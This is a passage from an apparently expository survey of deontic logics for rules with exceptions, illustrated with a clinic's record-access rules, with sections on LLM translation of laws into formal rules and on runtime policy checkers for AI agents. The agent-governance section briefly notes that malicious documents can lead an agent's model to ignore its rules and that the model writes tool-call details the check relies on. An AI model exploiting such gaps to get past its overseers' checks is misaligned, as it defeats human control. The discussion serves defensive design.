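An access can comply with every duty by having consent and a log entry, so the consent and logging duties have rank 0. The reporting duty applies to accesses without consent, which have already broken the consent duty, so it has rank 1. Nothing distinguishes emergency accesses from other accesses yet, so they have rank 0 and all the same duties, including the duty to have a log entry.

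The managers now add the emergency rule as a permission:

EmergencyAccess ⊏~P ¬Consented

An emergency access cannot both lack consent and comply with the consent duty, so the program marks the permission as exceptional and records that no fully compliant access is an emergency access. The whole class of emergency accesses moves to rank 1. When the managers ask what emergency accesses ought to be, the drowning problem recurs for duties, because the program drops both duties of rank 0, logging as well as consent.

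Because permission is the absence of a prohibition, losing the duty to log means the knowledge base entails that emergency accesses may go unlogged. Nobody at the clinic wrote or intended this permission. It applies even to an emergency access with consent, because the entire class has rank 1.

The knowledge base drops the duty to log an access when the access lacks consent, even if there is no emergency, and it did so before the managers added the permission. It also drops the duty to have consent when an access has no log entry. An agent that breaks either duty is therefore released from the other, which is a worse fault in a rule system than predicting too little.

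The last column of this table shows the answers after the managers repair the rules by restating the logging duty for both special cases: EmergencyAccess ⊏~N Logged and Access ⊓ ¬Consented ⊏~N Logged.

| Question | Without the permission | With the permission | With the permission and restated duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| May emergency accesses lack consent? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ought emergency accesses to be logged? | Yes | No | Yes |
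| May emergency accesses go unlogged? | No | Yes | No |
| Ought other accesses without consent to be logged? | No | No | Yes |
| Ought emergency accesses without consent to be reported? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The managers need both restated duties, because the one for accesses without consent does not cover an emergency access with consent, and the one for emergencies does not cover the curious agent. Even with both, if an agent opens a record without consent and then fails to report it, the access moves up another rank and the logging duty disappears again, until someone restates it for accesses that lack both consent and a report.

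Casini and colleagues acknowledge that rational closure has well-known limits and suggest adopting one of its extensions in their framework. Even lexicographic closure, which avoids the drowning problem, would not fix every problem with the clinic's norms, because one of those problems concerns the ordering itself.

### Emergencies that ought not to happen

After the managers add the permission, the knowledge base also entails Access ⊏~N ¬EmergencyAccess, meaning that accesses ought not to be emergency accesses. This follows from the definition of "ought" because all the fully compliant accesses are non-emergencies. The conclusion does not depend on emergencies being bad. If the managers allowed the agent to open records without consent to send appointment reminders, the knowledge base would likewise entail that accesses ought not to be for reminders.

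The ordering also gives a permitted emergency access the same rank as an ordinary access without consent that the agent has reported, although the first is an exception and the second a violation. Further permissions make this worse. Suppose the doctor persuades the managers to add a permission not to report emergency accesses without consent. Emergency accesses then move to rank 2, which makes them less compliant than the reported violation, because the managers have permitted two departures from the rules instead of one.

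The managers can still distinguish exceptions from violations, but only by asking about the right class. The answer is yes if they ask whether emergency accesses may lack consent, and no if they ask about other accesses. Asking about accesses that already lack consent is useless, because even the best of those lack consent. Logics based on rankings generally have trouble deriving a current duty from a conditional duty and a fact. Engesser and Ciabattoni list this as the main weakness of these logics, but praise their treatment of contrary-to-duty obligations.

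### Defeasible Deontic Logic

Another tradition works directly from the rules instead of ranking worlds. Defeasible Deontic Logic adds duties and permissions to Nute's defeasible logic, which already has explicit priorities and defeaters. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee et al., 2026) calls it the established response to the paradoxes of standard deontic logic. Researchers still use it. For example, *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in it.

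*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) describes a version of defeasible logic with several kinds of permission. A knowledge base in this logic consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, which determines which rule wins when two conflict. A rule with the arrow ⇒O introduces a duty, and one with ⇒P introduces a permission. The operator ⊗ lists fallback duties in order, so *a* ⊗ *b* means that *a* is obligatory and that *b* becomes obligatory if *a* doesn't happen.

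Their example is an Australian law that forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence, on pain of 2,000 penalty units. One rule contains the prohibition and, after ⊗, the penalty. Another permits credit activities for anyone with a licence, and the author states that it beats the prohibition. The clinic's norms have the same shape:

- r1: Access ⇒O Consented ⊗ Reported
- r2: Access ⇒O Logged
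- r3: EmergencyAccess ⇒P ¬Consented
- r3 > r1

The program derives duties and permissions by the same test as other conclusions in Nute's logic, with two additions. If a permission opposes a duty, only a rule that imposes a duty can defeat the permission. Two permissions never conflict, so the agent may have permission both to open a record and to leave it closed.

| Facts | Consent | Log entry | Report |
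|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency access, no consent | May go without it | Duty | No duty |
| Other access, no consent | Duty, violated | Duty | Duty |
| Other access, consent field empty | Duty, treated as violated | Duty | Duty |

The logging duty holds in every row. Rule r3 opposes r1 and does not affect r2, whereas rational closure drops whole ranks of duties. The rules also don't imply that emergencies ought not to happen, because none of them has that conclusion.

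The last row follows from the definition of a fallback duty, which takes effect when the earlier duty holds and what that duty requires is either known to be false or not known to be true. An empty consent field is therefore treated as missing consent. This suits the clinic better than presuming that the patient agreed, but it will also produce reports about accesses for which a nurse only forgot the form.

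The two formalisms differ on whether emergency access must be reported. In the description logic, the reporting duty applies to every access without consent, permitted or not, as the privacy officer wants. In r1, the ⊗ makes the report a response to a violation. An emergency access violates nothing, so the agent has no duty to report it, as the doctor wants. The privacy officer could still get the other result by adding a separate rule, Access, ¬Consented ⇒O Reported. The managers have to decide which rule they mean, but the notation has a different formula for each.

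The choice between ⊗ and a separate rule affects the clinic's compliance record too. Governatori and colleagues consider a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, or else add 5 per cent interest, or failing that 10 per cent. If the contract is a single rule with ⊗, a customer who pays late with 10 per cent interest has complied with it, though to a lesser degree. If each step is a separate rule, the same customer has violated two of them. The first reading seems right for an invoice but wrong for medical records, since a report doesn't make up for opening someone's file without asking. The clinic could write the reporting rule separately, with "consent is obligatory" and "there is no consent" as its conditions. The rule would then apply only to violations, and the violations would stay on the record.

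People have to set the priorities by hand. If the managers forget to include r3 > r1, the consent duty and the emergency permission block each other, and the program derives neither. It doesn't automatically prefer the more specific rule, as rational closure would. Olson and colleagues list the three usual ways to choose: prefer the more specific rule, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. These can disagree, for instance when a hospital group issues a new general policy and the clinic has an older rule for emergencies, so someone still has to decide which takes precedence. The superiority relation also must not contain cycles, because the proof that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden depends on this.

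The logic is fast. Governatori and colleagues show that computing all the conclusions takes time proportional to the size of the knowledge base. But their rules use true-or-false facts, without classes linked by relations, so the managers get answers about one described situation at a time. To learn whether every kind of emergency access keeps its logging duty, they would have to examine the rules or try many combinations of facts. Casini and colleagues know of no work that uses this tradition to add duties to description logics.

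### Horty's asparagus and Parent's two rankings

The philosopher John Horty doubted for decades that rankings of worlds could represent rules with exceptions. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, sets out to answer him. Horty's example has three rules of etiquette:

- Do not eat with your fingers.
- Put your napkin on your lap.
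- If you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers.

Given only a rule against eating with fingers, we should conclude that it applies to asparagus too. If we then add an exception for asparagus, we should withdraw that conclusion but still conclude that a napkin should be on the lap. Traditional logics that rank worlds are monotonic, so adding a rule never removes a conclusion.

Horty's deeper objection is that the rules imply you ought not to be served asparagus. If nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but people do in the best worlds with asparagus, then the best worlds contain no asparagus. Horty did not think that cold asparagus was "the sort of thing that should force us to consider nonideal worlds". Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception, and notes that it also arises in Lehmann's lexicographic method. The same fallacy affected the clinic's emergencies.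 Switching from rational to lexicographic closure could restore the logging duty, but the reasoner would still infer that emergency accesses ought not to happen.

Parent's solution ranks worlds separately by normality and by how good they are, and computes the two rankings differently. For normality, it counts broken expectations, starting with the most specific, as Lehmann does. A penguin that flies on artificial wings is even less normal than one that doesn't fly.

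The same counting would be wrong for duties. Someone who eats asparagus with their fingers has done nothing wrong, so the general rule against eating with one's fingers should not count against them. In Parent's ranking, a broken duty doesn't count as violated if a more specific duty that overrides it applies. One world is at least as good as another if every duty violated in it is also violated in the other. Eating asparagus with one's fingers therefore ranks equally with eating something else with a fork.

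A duty overrides another if their conclusions conflict, its condition is more specific, and that condition is compatible with obeying the other duty. The last requirement separates exceptions from violations. "If you kill, kill gently" applies only to people who have already broken the rule against killing, so it can't override that rule. Someone served asparagus can still keep their fingers clean, so the rule about asparagus can override the rule about fingers. At the clinic, there can be consent in an emergency, so a rule about emergencies can be an exception to the consent duty, but a rule whose condition is "no consent" can't.

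To evaluate the duty "If A, it ought to be that B", the reasoner compares the most normal worlds where A and B are both true with the most normal worlds where A is true and B is false. The duty holds if, for at least one world in the first group, no world in the second group is at least as good. Without this restriction to normal worlds, the general rule against eating with one's fingers would be lost, because eating asparagus with one's fingers is as good as any other way of eating. Parent calls this loss a "drowning effect", but it differs from the drowning problem, in which an unrelated default stops applying to a special case.

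With the added statement that people are normally not served asparagus, Parent gets all four intended results. The general rule about fingers still holds but doesn't extend to asparagus, the napkin rule does extend to asparagus, and nothing prohibits asparagus. The napkin result is an instance of a general theorem: a duty that no other duty overrides extends to every more specific case in which one can still fulfil it. In this logic, the logging duty would extend to emergencies and to accesses that violate the consent rule, without anyone having to restate it.

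However, the clinic could not simply adopt this logic. Its emergency rule is a permission that acts as an exception, and Parent leaves such permissions to future work, along with priorities between duties and most of the software. The managers could write the rule as a duty to proceed without consent in an emergency, but then the agent would have to skip asking even a patient who is awake and able to answer. The general duty also requires a statement that the circumstances of each exception are not normal. This is easy to state in the asparagus example, but a trauma unit, where emergencies are routine, would have to call emergencies abnormal to keep its consent duty for everyone else.

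### Permitted unless forbidden, or forbidden unless permitted

"Permitted" has two senses, and the formalisms differ in which they can express. An act is weakly permitted if nothing forbids it, and strongly permitted if some rule explicitly allows it. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) explains that strong permission does not follow from the absence of a duty, because an act can be neither obligatory nor explicitly permitted.

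Casini and colleagues use only the weak sense. Their procedure reports that Cs may be Ds whenever it fails to derive that they ought not to be. An author can write a permission explicitly, as the clinic did for emergencies, but the program's answer doesn't show whether a permission comes from a written rule or only from the lack of a derived prohibition. It reports "emergency accesses may lack consent", which comes from the managers' rule, in the same way as "emergency accesses may go unlogged", which it reports only because it derived no prohibition.

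Defeasible Deontic Logic can represent both weak and strong permission. An action is weakly permitted when the program cannot derive a prohibition against it. For strong permission, Governatori and colleagues describe using either a permissive rule, as in r3, or a defeater that blocks the prohibition without imposing a duty. They warn against encoding the exception as a duty. If someone encodes a sign allowing U-turns at a traffic light as a duty that overrides the general prohibition, every driver who sees the sign has to make a U-turn.

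An explicit permission can be useful even when nothing forbids the act yet, because it can protect the act from later prohibitions. If the managers explicitly permit patients to see their own records, and state that this rule overrides any restriction on disclosure, a restriction added next year will not remove the permission.

The two senses lead to different policies for an agent. Under "permitted unless forbidden", weak permission is enough for it to act. Under default deny, it needs strong permission. Some cases from the clinic show where the policies differ:

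| Proposed action | What the rules yield | Permitted unless forbidden | Default deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without consent in an emergency | Explicit permission | Act | Act |
| Send health information to an outsider | Prohibition | Refuse | Refuse |
| Copy a record to a new research system that no rule mentions | Nothing | Act | Refuse |
| Open the record of an unconscious patient who refused in writing, with no priority between the two rules | Neither prohibition nor explicit permission | Act | Refuse |

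In the last case, the two rules block each other, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the general policy, which nobody chose with this patient in mind.

In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins discuss cases where two duties conflict and a cautious reasoner derives neither. The reasoner may still have to decide whether the act is permitted, because another rule can depend on that permission. One option they consider is to treat both the act and its omission as permitted. If the clinic had a rule that the agent must inform the family whenever it is permitted to open an unconscious patient's record, that option would lead the agent to call the family of a patient who had asked for her record to stay closed.

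Default deny would not have stopped the agent from leaving out the clinic's log entry, because it only blocks actions that no rule allows, and an omission needs no permission. To find a lost duty, the rule writer has to go through the rules and check which duties still apply in each special case.

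## Translating written rules into formal ones

The clinic's managers translated only four sentences, and their formulas still implied a permission that nobody had written. Laws and company policies run to hundreds of sentences, and the people who encode them rarely wrote them. Researchers have tried to translate such rules by hand since at least the early 1980s, and language models now do part of the work.

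### The British Nationality Act

In July and August 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe the result, which covers about 50 of the Act's 73 pages and has about 500 rules. They used the rule format of Prolog, a programming language built on logic, in which each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. For people born in the UK, the main rule is roughly this:

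*x* becomes a British citizen on date *y* if *x* was born in the UK on *y*, the Act was in force on *y*, and *x* had a parent who was a citizen or settled in the UK on *y*.

The program determines whether Peter was a citizen in January 1984 by working backwards from that conclusion to its conditions. It prompts the user for missing facts, such as Peter's place of birth, and can list the rules it used to reach its answer.

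Sadri could not translate the Act one clause at a time, because later clauses changed what earlier ones had to record. The third subsection applies only to people who are not already citizens under the first two, so the program had to store the subsection and the date for each new citizen. Under provisions much later in the Act, a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children, and a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. Parenthood therefore depends on the date, so every rule with a parent in its conditions had to change. Sergot and colleagues write that the difficulty of a change was "largely a matter of luck", and they saw no alternative to trial and error for existing legislation.

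Sergot and colleagues also found a gap in the law. An abandoned newborn counts as a citizen unless someone shows that the child does not qualify. If the parents turn up later and neither was a citizen or settled in the UK, that conclusion has to be withdrawn, but they found no provision for this in the Act. They suggest that formal rules could help people draft laws as well as apply them.

Philip Leith attacked the approach in the 1980s in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) argues that judges interpret legislation in a social context, which a list of conditions leaves out. He also says that developers rarely studied what lawyers needed and that hardly anyone used the systems they built. He further objects that "if … then" in logic differs from its ordinary meaning.

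The last objection seems the weakest, because a Prolog rule only lets the program step from conditions to a conclusion, which is close to how a reader applies a clause. The point about interpretation is stronger, but Sergot and colleagues had limited their claims. They said that they were not simulating legal reasoning and never meant to build a fully working system. They chose the Act partly because it had no case law yet, which made it unusually easy to encode. Formal rules have done best where the facts are also easy to establish. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tax software the field's clearest success so far, because its inputs are mostly dates, amounts and codes that are already digital.

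### One formal rule for each provision

Many people who encode laws aim for isomorphism, in which each formal rule matches one provision of the text. *Isomorphism and argumentation* (2009) attributes this aim largely to software engineering. The maintainer knows which rule to edit when a provision changes, and a lawyer can check each rule against the text.

Exceptions make this harder, because legislation often states a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. Writing the exceptions into the general rule mixes several provisions in one formula. Sergot and colleagues avoided this when they formalized section 11 of the Act. Their rule for subsection 1 gives people citizenship unless subsection 2 prevents it, and a separate rule defines whom subsection 2 excludes. Defaults and explicit priorities also let an author keep a general rule separate from its exceptions.

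In other places, the formal rules could not follow the Act's wording. The Act covers people who would have become citizens "but for" having died. The drafters chose this phrase to avoid spelling out the details, but Sergot and colleagues had to work out what it meant for each route to citizenship and write additional rules for people who had died.

The clinic has the same problem on a small scale. Under rational closure, its managers needed three formulas for the duty to log accesses, a general one and a restatement for each of two special cases. If they change the English rule to "log each access within an hour", they have to find and edit all three. One formula would be enough with a method that keeps unrelated duties in force, so the choice of semantics also affects how easy the rules are to maintain.

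Isomorphism also assumes that each provision has one meaning. *Legal interpretation in expert systems* (1993) objects that lawyers can often interpret a provision in several ways, and proposes a model that allows for this. For example, a single formula for the clinic's reporting rule hides the disagreement between the doctor and the privacy officer.

### From a sentence to a SHACL shape

Hand translation is slow, so researchers have tried language models. Wiles asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong norm, and two of those imposed a duty on the wrong people. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but these errors are still worth checking for because the code can run without any sign of them.

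Kaewsawee et al. divide the work into steps in PolicyKG, so that a person can inspect the result of each one. They applied it to 81 pages of policies from the Asian Institute of Technology:

1. A program extracts the text and splits it into sentences, 1,663 in all.
2. A filter keeps sentences with words such as "must" and "may", and a language model labels each as a duty, a permission, a prohibition or not a rule. This leaves 443 rules.
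3. The model writes each rule as a formula with one operator, O for a duty, P for a permission or F for a prohibition.
4. A fixed template turns the formula into a SHACL shape, the kind of data check that the clinic could use for empty consent fields. A duty becomes a minimum of one value for some property, and a prohibition a maximum of zero. A permission becomes a note that reports no violation.

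One of their examples is "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester". The formula is O(payFee(*x*)) for every student *x*, and the shape requires each student to have at least one value for payFee. As printed, both leave out "before each semester", so a student who paid only once, in her first year, would pass the check for the rest of her degree.

| What Kaewsawee et al. measured | Result |
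|---|---|
| Rules with the correct type | 86.9% (385 of 443) |
| Duties recognised | 290 of 308 |
| Permissions recognised | 49 of 75 |
| Prohibitions recognised | 46 of 60 |
| Rules with a well-formed formula | 79.2% (351 of 443) |
| F1 score on 69 shapes, tested with positive and negative cases | .866 |

The model labelled 22 of the 75 permissions as duties. At the clinic, this mistake would turn "the agent may proceed without consent" into an order to proceed without it. People also find "may" difficult. When Kaewsawee et al. reviewed their human labels, they found twelve rules wrongly labelled as permissions. Ten were duties in which "may" expressed only a possibility, and two contained "may not".

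A well-formed formula can still be wrong, as the tuition example shows. For the 92 rules without a well-formed formula, most of them long, compound or bulleted sentences, the model wrote the shape directly, so a reviewer has no formula to check. The F1 score combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct), which was .977, with recall (the share of actual positives that the test finds), which was .778. Most errors were therefore omissions. The 69 shapes were those that had test cases, and the same project produced both the shapes and the reference answers.

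On 200 clauses from lease contracts, the classifier's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the different types, fell from .810 to .370. Its score for permissions was .038. Leases often express a permission as "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the classifier treated "shall" as a sign of a duty. Kaewsawee et al. suggest adapting PolicyKG's vocabulary list to leases, but that list only affects step 4. This error happens in step 2, so the classifier would need its own list of cue phrases.

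These figures come from Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and do not show what the strongest models can do. A stronger model might well read "shall be entitled to" correctly, but it would not fix how PolicyKG handles exceptions, which doesn't depend on the model. For a rule such as "the Registrar may waive the prerequisite in cases of documented hardship", PolicyKG records that one shape overrides another. It recorded twelve such relations, but the system does not use them in reasoning. If the clinic's rules went through PolicyKG, the output might include a record that the emergency rule overrides the consent rule, but the SHACL check would still report every emergency access without consent as a violation.

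### Matching the vocabulary

A shape is also useless if its property has a different name in the data, because the check would always find zero values. Everyone would fail the check for a duty and pass the check for a prohibition, and nobody would notice that the prohibition had no effect.

PolicyKG gives the model a list of permitted names to choose from. Kaewsawee et al. tested this on 15 rules from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with names from the Data Privacy Vocabulary as the target. Without the list, the model invented names such as "transfersData" where the vocabulary has "DataTransfer", and only 1 of the 15 matched exactly. With the list, 11 matched. When a program searched the vocabulary and offered the model only the ten most similar names, 9 matched. The test shows that a list helps, but 15 rules are too few to show that the full list is better than a search.

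### Agents that check each other's rules

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, used several AI agents to write and check formal versions of GDPR provisions. A drafting agent writes a short scenario that ends in a yes-or-no legal question, a rule with conditions and exceptions, and a list of facts from the scenario. An ordinary program applies the rule to the facts. Four other agents then score the scenario, the form of the rule, the logic and the legal content from 0 to 100, and the drafting agent revises until the average score passes 70. The average is a weak safeguard because a draft with full marks on three scores and zero for legal content would still pass with 75.

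Of the 400 samples that passed, six human annotators selected 120 that seemed clear and unambiguous and sorted them into good and bad cases, which a legal expert then reviewed. Each annotator looked at different samples, so the study has no measure of how often they would have agreed. Its main results are descriptions of what went right and wrong.

The agents did well when a provision listed definite conditions. In one case, a customer of a fitness app asks for her data in a form she can take to a competitor, and the company offers only screenshots or PDF summaries. The rule correctly gives her the right to her data, whatever the company does. In a similar case, the drafter wrongly made a successful identity check a condition for having the right. The company may need to check who is asking before it hands over data, but the customer has the right before the check is complete.

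A more serious error concerned a manufacturer that hired an occupational health provider to examine its machine operators. The GDPR lets the provider process the operators' health data for occupational medicine. The formal version applied this exception to the whole examination programme, so it also allowed the manufacturer's personnel department to use anxiety scores and medication records. The clinic avoids a similar mistake by attaching consent to each access instead of to the patient.

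Some agents also reached the expected answer in the wrong way. When a sample's label was "false", the agent that extracted facts sometimes extracted none, so the rule could only produce "false". A test that compares only final answers would count this as a success.

### "Known to be false" and "not known to be true"

Nguyen and colleagues found another error that did not change the answers in their samples but could easily change them elsewhere. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing health data and other sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as protecting someone's vital interests. The drafter wrote a rule that concludes "no exception applies" when eight conditions hold. One of them is "no_vital_interests_basis", which must appear explicitly among the facts.

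Suppose the facts rule out the other seven exceptions. The table shows when each version of the rule concludes that no exception applies.

| What the facts state about vital interests | Rule as drafted | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| They justify the processing | No | No |
| They do not justify it | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | No | Yes |

In the last row, the drafted rule cannot establish that the exceptions are absent, so it cannot establish that the processing is unlawful. A company could benefit by recording nothing. Under the corrected rule, an exception does not apply unless someone shows that it does, so whoever relies on the exception has the burden of proof. The study's samples gave the right answers only because the drafter had also listed every absence as a fact.

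In logic, classical negation means "known to be false", and negation as failure means "not known to be true". The drafter used classical negation where the law needed negation as failure. The opposite mistake is possible with the British Nationality Act. The Act treats an abandoned newborn as having a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", so the program should grant citizenship unless it can show that neither parent qualifies.

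Suppose nobody knows who a child's parents are. If the program uses negation as failure, it looks for a qualifying parent, finds none and concludes that neither parent qualifies. The child does not get citizenship, which is the reverse of what the Act intends. With classical negation, the program would need positive evidence that neither parent qualifies, and it has none, so the child is a citizen. Sergot and colleagues got this result by requiring the program to identify both parents before it checked whether they failed to qualify.

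English uses the same words for both kinds of negation, so a translator has to work out from each provision who should lose when information is missing. The clinic's phrase "without consent" doesn't settle whether an empty consent field counts as a lack of consent.

### Evidence that is missing or contradictory

A patient's file may also contain both a signed consent form and a written refusal. Yang, Wu and Ji (2026), in *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning*, present a notation, MONIR, that keeps such cases apart. It sits between the text of a technical standard and the program that checks compliance. For each fact, MONIR records separately whether there is evidence for it and whether there is evidence against it, which gives four possible readings. If we apply their definitions to the clinic's duty to have consent, and leave emergencies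 aside, we get these results:

| Evidence about consent | Reading | State of the duty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed form | Positive only | Fulfilled | Compliant |
| Written refusal | Negative only | Violated | Noncompliant |
| Neither | No support | Unknown | Undetermined |
| Both | Conflicting | Fulfilled and violated | Noncompliant and conflicted |

This suits the clinic better than a single label for the last three rows, because staff should look for a missing form, ask the patient about contradictory forms and respect a refusal.

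However, the clinic would have to be careful with exemptions. Suppose it writes the emergency rule as an exemption from the consent duty, and one message reports an emergency while another denies it. Under MONIR's definitions, the exemption takes effect if there is some evidence for the emergency, even if there is also evidence against it. The consent duty then no longer applies, and the verdict for opening a record without consent is "conflicted" but not "noncompliant". An agent that stops only when the verdict is "noncompliant" would open the record.

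Yang and colleagues prove that a program can compute the verdicts in polynomial time when the evidence is fixed. Determining whether some way of filling in the missing facts would lead to a violation is harder, and they prove that this problem is NP-complete. They don't test the notation on a real standard, so we don't yet know how well people or language models can write rules in it.

### Exceptions nobody wrote down

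All these methods start from a text, and the text may leave out what experienced staff know. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that organisations usually write down what to do but not where the instruction fails. Their example is a customer-service rule to show empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. Experienced staff may know that repeated sympathy only annoys a customer who wants to know the refund amount. An AI system given only the written rule has to guess this.

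Li and Zhao propose collecting pairs of similar cases, one where the rule worked and one where it failed, and looking for the smallest difference that explains the different outcomes. In their example, the difference is whether the customer needs sympathy or a concrete remedy. The organisation can then replace "escalate complex cases" with a more useful instruction to escalate when the agent can't tell which the customer needs.

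Such a difference often requires a new class in the knowledge base. Suppose a patient at the clinic signed a consent form while a controlling relative stood beside her, and later complained that the agent had opened her record. A nurse would have known to ask her again in private. The managers can't write an exception for cases like hers until they distinguish consent given freely from consent given under pressure. Defaults make the exception easy to add, but the managers first have to notice that it is missing. A language model might suggest it, but the managers would still have to decide whether they agree.

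Li and Zhao's proposed method still needs testing, and they point out a difficulty with it. Staff may stop reporting failures if they expect a permanent record of them under their names. The clinic would then lose the information it needs to find its unwritten exceptions.

### Vague terms

The British Nationality Act requires some applicants to be "of good character" but does not define the phrase. Sergot and colleagues left such terms undefined and let the program give qualified answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They treated official discretion similarly. Where the Home Secretary may extend a time limit in special circumstances, they wrote a separate rule that applies if the Home Secretary has decided to do so. This encodes the Act exactly, but a person still has to judge whether an applicant is of good character or whether circumstances are special.

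A drafter can easily hide a judgment in a list of facts. In one scenario from the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a customer orders an asthma inhaler from an online pharmacy and leaves the box for marketing emails unticked. The GDPR allows some processing of personal data that is necessary for a company's legitimate interests, unless the customer's rights outweigh them. The drafting agent listed as facts that the emails were necessary for those interests and that the customer's rights did not outweigh them. The checking agents accepted this, although these were the points a lawyer would have disputed. A reviewer who read only the rule would have found nothing wrong with it.

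The clinic's own term "emergency" is vague, and counts-as statements settle only the clear cases. A program that advises an official can answer "yes, if this is an emergency" and let the official decide whether it is one. The clinic's agent has to open the record or refuse, so the managers also need to decide who judges the unclear cases and what the agent should do while it waits.

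## Checking a software agent's actions against the rules

Before the clinic's agent opens a record, it has to find out whether the rules allow it, and something has to stop it if they don't. Most AI agents now use a large language model to choose their actions, which it carries out by calling tools, such as a program that fetches a record or makes a payment. Developers can put the rules in the model's instructions, but the model may misread them, and text in a malicious document may cause it to ignore them. Several companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon, therefore offer a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools and blocks calls the rules don't allow.

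*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of such a program, AgenticRei. Its rules are OWL statements, so they can refer to the classes of an ontology, and they include duties as well as permissions and prohibitions. The rules use an older policy language, Rei, which Kagal (*Rei*, 2002) designed for systems in which people and programs share devices such as printers.

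### From a tool call to a verdict

Suppose the clinic's agent calls a tool to open a patient's record. AgenticRei handles the call in three steps:

1. It turns the call into a triple of subject, action and resource, such as "clinic agent, open, record 17". It also collects any credentials that come with the request, such as a signed approval, and discards those from issuers that the policy does not trust.
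2. A reasoner called RDFox looks for prohibitions and permissions that match the triple. The verdict is "permit", "prohibit" or, if no rule matches, "default deny". A "permit" comes with any duties attached to the permission.
3. If the verdict is "permit", the tool runs, and AgenticRei adds the text of the duties to the result that the agent receives. Otherwise the tool does not run, and the agent receives a message about the policy violation.

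Messages to other agents go through the same steps. The language model plays no part in deciding whether an action is allowed, so if an attacker gets it to attempt a forbidden action, the action is still refused.

However, the model can influence the facts the verdict is based on, because it writes the details of the tool call. In a discount policy from AWS's post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the customer's tier comes from a signed token, which the model can't alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. For the same reason, the clinic should rely on a declaration signed by a member of staff to establish that there is an emergency, not on a field that the agent fills in.

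AgenticRei can't yet verify the signature on a credential. The prototype simulates this step by checking only that the credential names a trusted issuer. Joshi and colleagues are still connecting the prototype to production agent software, and they illustrate it with example policies rather than a trial in a working organisation.

In preliminary measurements, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The reasoner took less than 1 millisecond of that, because it works out class memberships when it loads the rules and then only looks up the answer. Passing the request between programs took most of the remaining time. The programs ran on the same machine, so a clinic with a separate policy server would probably wait longer.

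If the reasoner crashes or takes too long, the verdict is also "default deny". This is sensible for payments, which can usually wait. But at the clinic, a server fault would keep an unconscious patient's record closed, so staff would need another way to open it.

### Duties, dispensations and priorities

AgenticRei attaches duties to permissions. In one example, any agent may install software on a managed computer, but it must then notify the organisation's chief information security officer.

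A dispensation waives a duty. *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, by Kagal, Finin and Joshi, gives the example of John, who no longer has to pay alimony once his former wife remarries. To lift a prohibition, the policy author instead writes a permission and states that it has priority over the prohibition. Joshi and colleagues use this method for a ban on exporting regulated datasets, where a permission for agents with a credential from the compliance authority overrides the ban. The priority is a named statement in the knowledge base, so an auditor can find it and the organisation can control who may change it.

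In Rei, as in Defeasible Deontic Logic, the rule author states each priority, whereas a description logic with defaults infers priorities from how specific the rules are. An exception affects only the rules it names, so there is no drowning problem.

Rei's rules also contain no assumptions about what is normal. When access-18 had an empty consent field, rational closure implied that the patient had consented. AgenticRei would deny access to the record, because a permission that requires consent would not match. In "default deny", "default" refers to what happens when no rule applies, not to what is typical.

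The clinic might write its rules in this form:

- The agent may open a record with the patient's consent, and must then log the access.
- The agent may open a record in an emergency.

The logging duty again doesn't apply to emergency accesses, this time because the managers attached it to only one of the two permissions. The original Rei also lets an author impose a duty directly on everyone who meets some condition, which would avoid having to attach it to each permission. But as Joshi and colleagues describe AgenticRei, its verdicts include only the duties attached to a permission.

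The reporting rule, by contrast, becomes almost unnecessary, because it applies to accesses without consent and AgenticRei would block all of those except emergencies. Unless the agent can get around the check, the managers only have to decide whether to attach a reporting duty to the emergency permission, which is what the doctor and the privacy officer disagree about.

### A payments policy, as printed

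Joshi and colleagues' longest example is an agent that makes payments for a financial firm. The agent must not make a high-value payment on its own, but it may with approval from the treasury. If a permitted payment exceeds a regulatory threshold, the agent must also file a report with FinCEN, the US agency that collects such reports. The policy is meant to prevent "authority creep", in which staff gradually let an agent do more without anyone deciding that it should.

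The policy is only an illustration, but the printed listing is complete enough to apply by hand. In plain English, its rules are:

- The agent may not make a high-value payment.
- The agent may make a payment if it has treasury approval, and must then file a report. This permission beats the prohibition.
- The agent need not file the report if the counterparty is exempt.
- The agent may not do anything that no rule permits.

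In the listing, the treasury's approval works through a permission with priority, although the description calls it a dispensation. The listing's only dispensation is for exempt counterparties.

The verdicts in the last column below come from applying the printed rules to a counterparty that is not exempt, because Joshi and colleagues do not give verdicts for particular payments. A "small" payment is below both thresholds.

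| Payment | Treasury approval | Apparent intention | Printed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value | Yes | Permit; report if above the reporting threshold | Permit; report |
| High-value | No | Refuse | Refuse, because of the prohibition |
| Small | Yes | Permit; no report | Permit; report |
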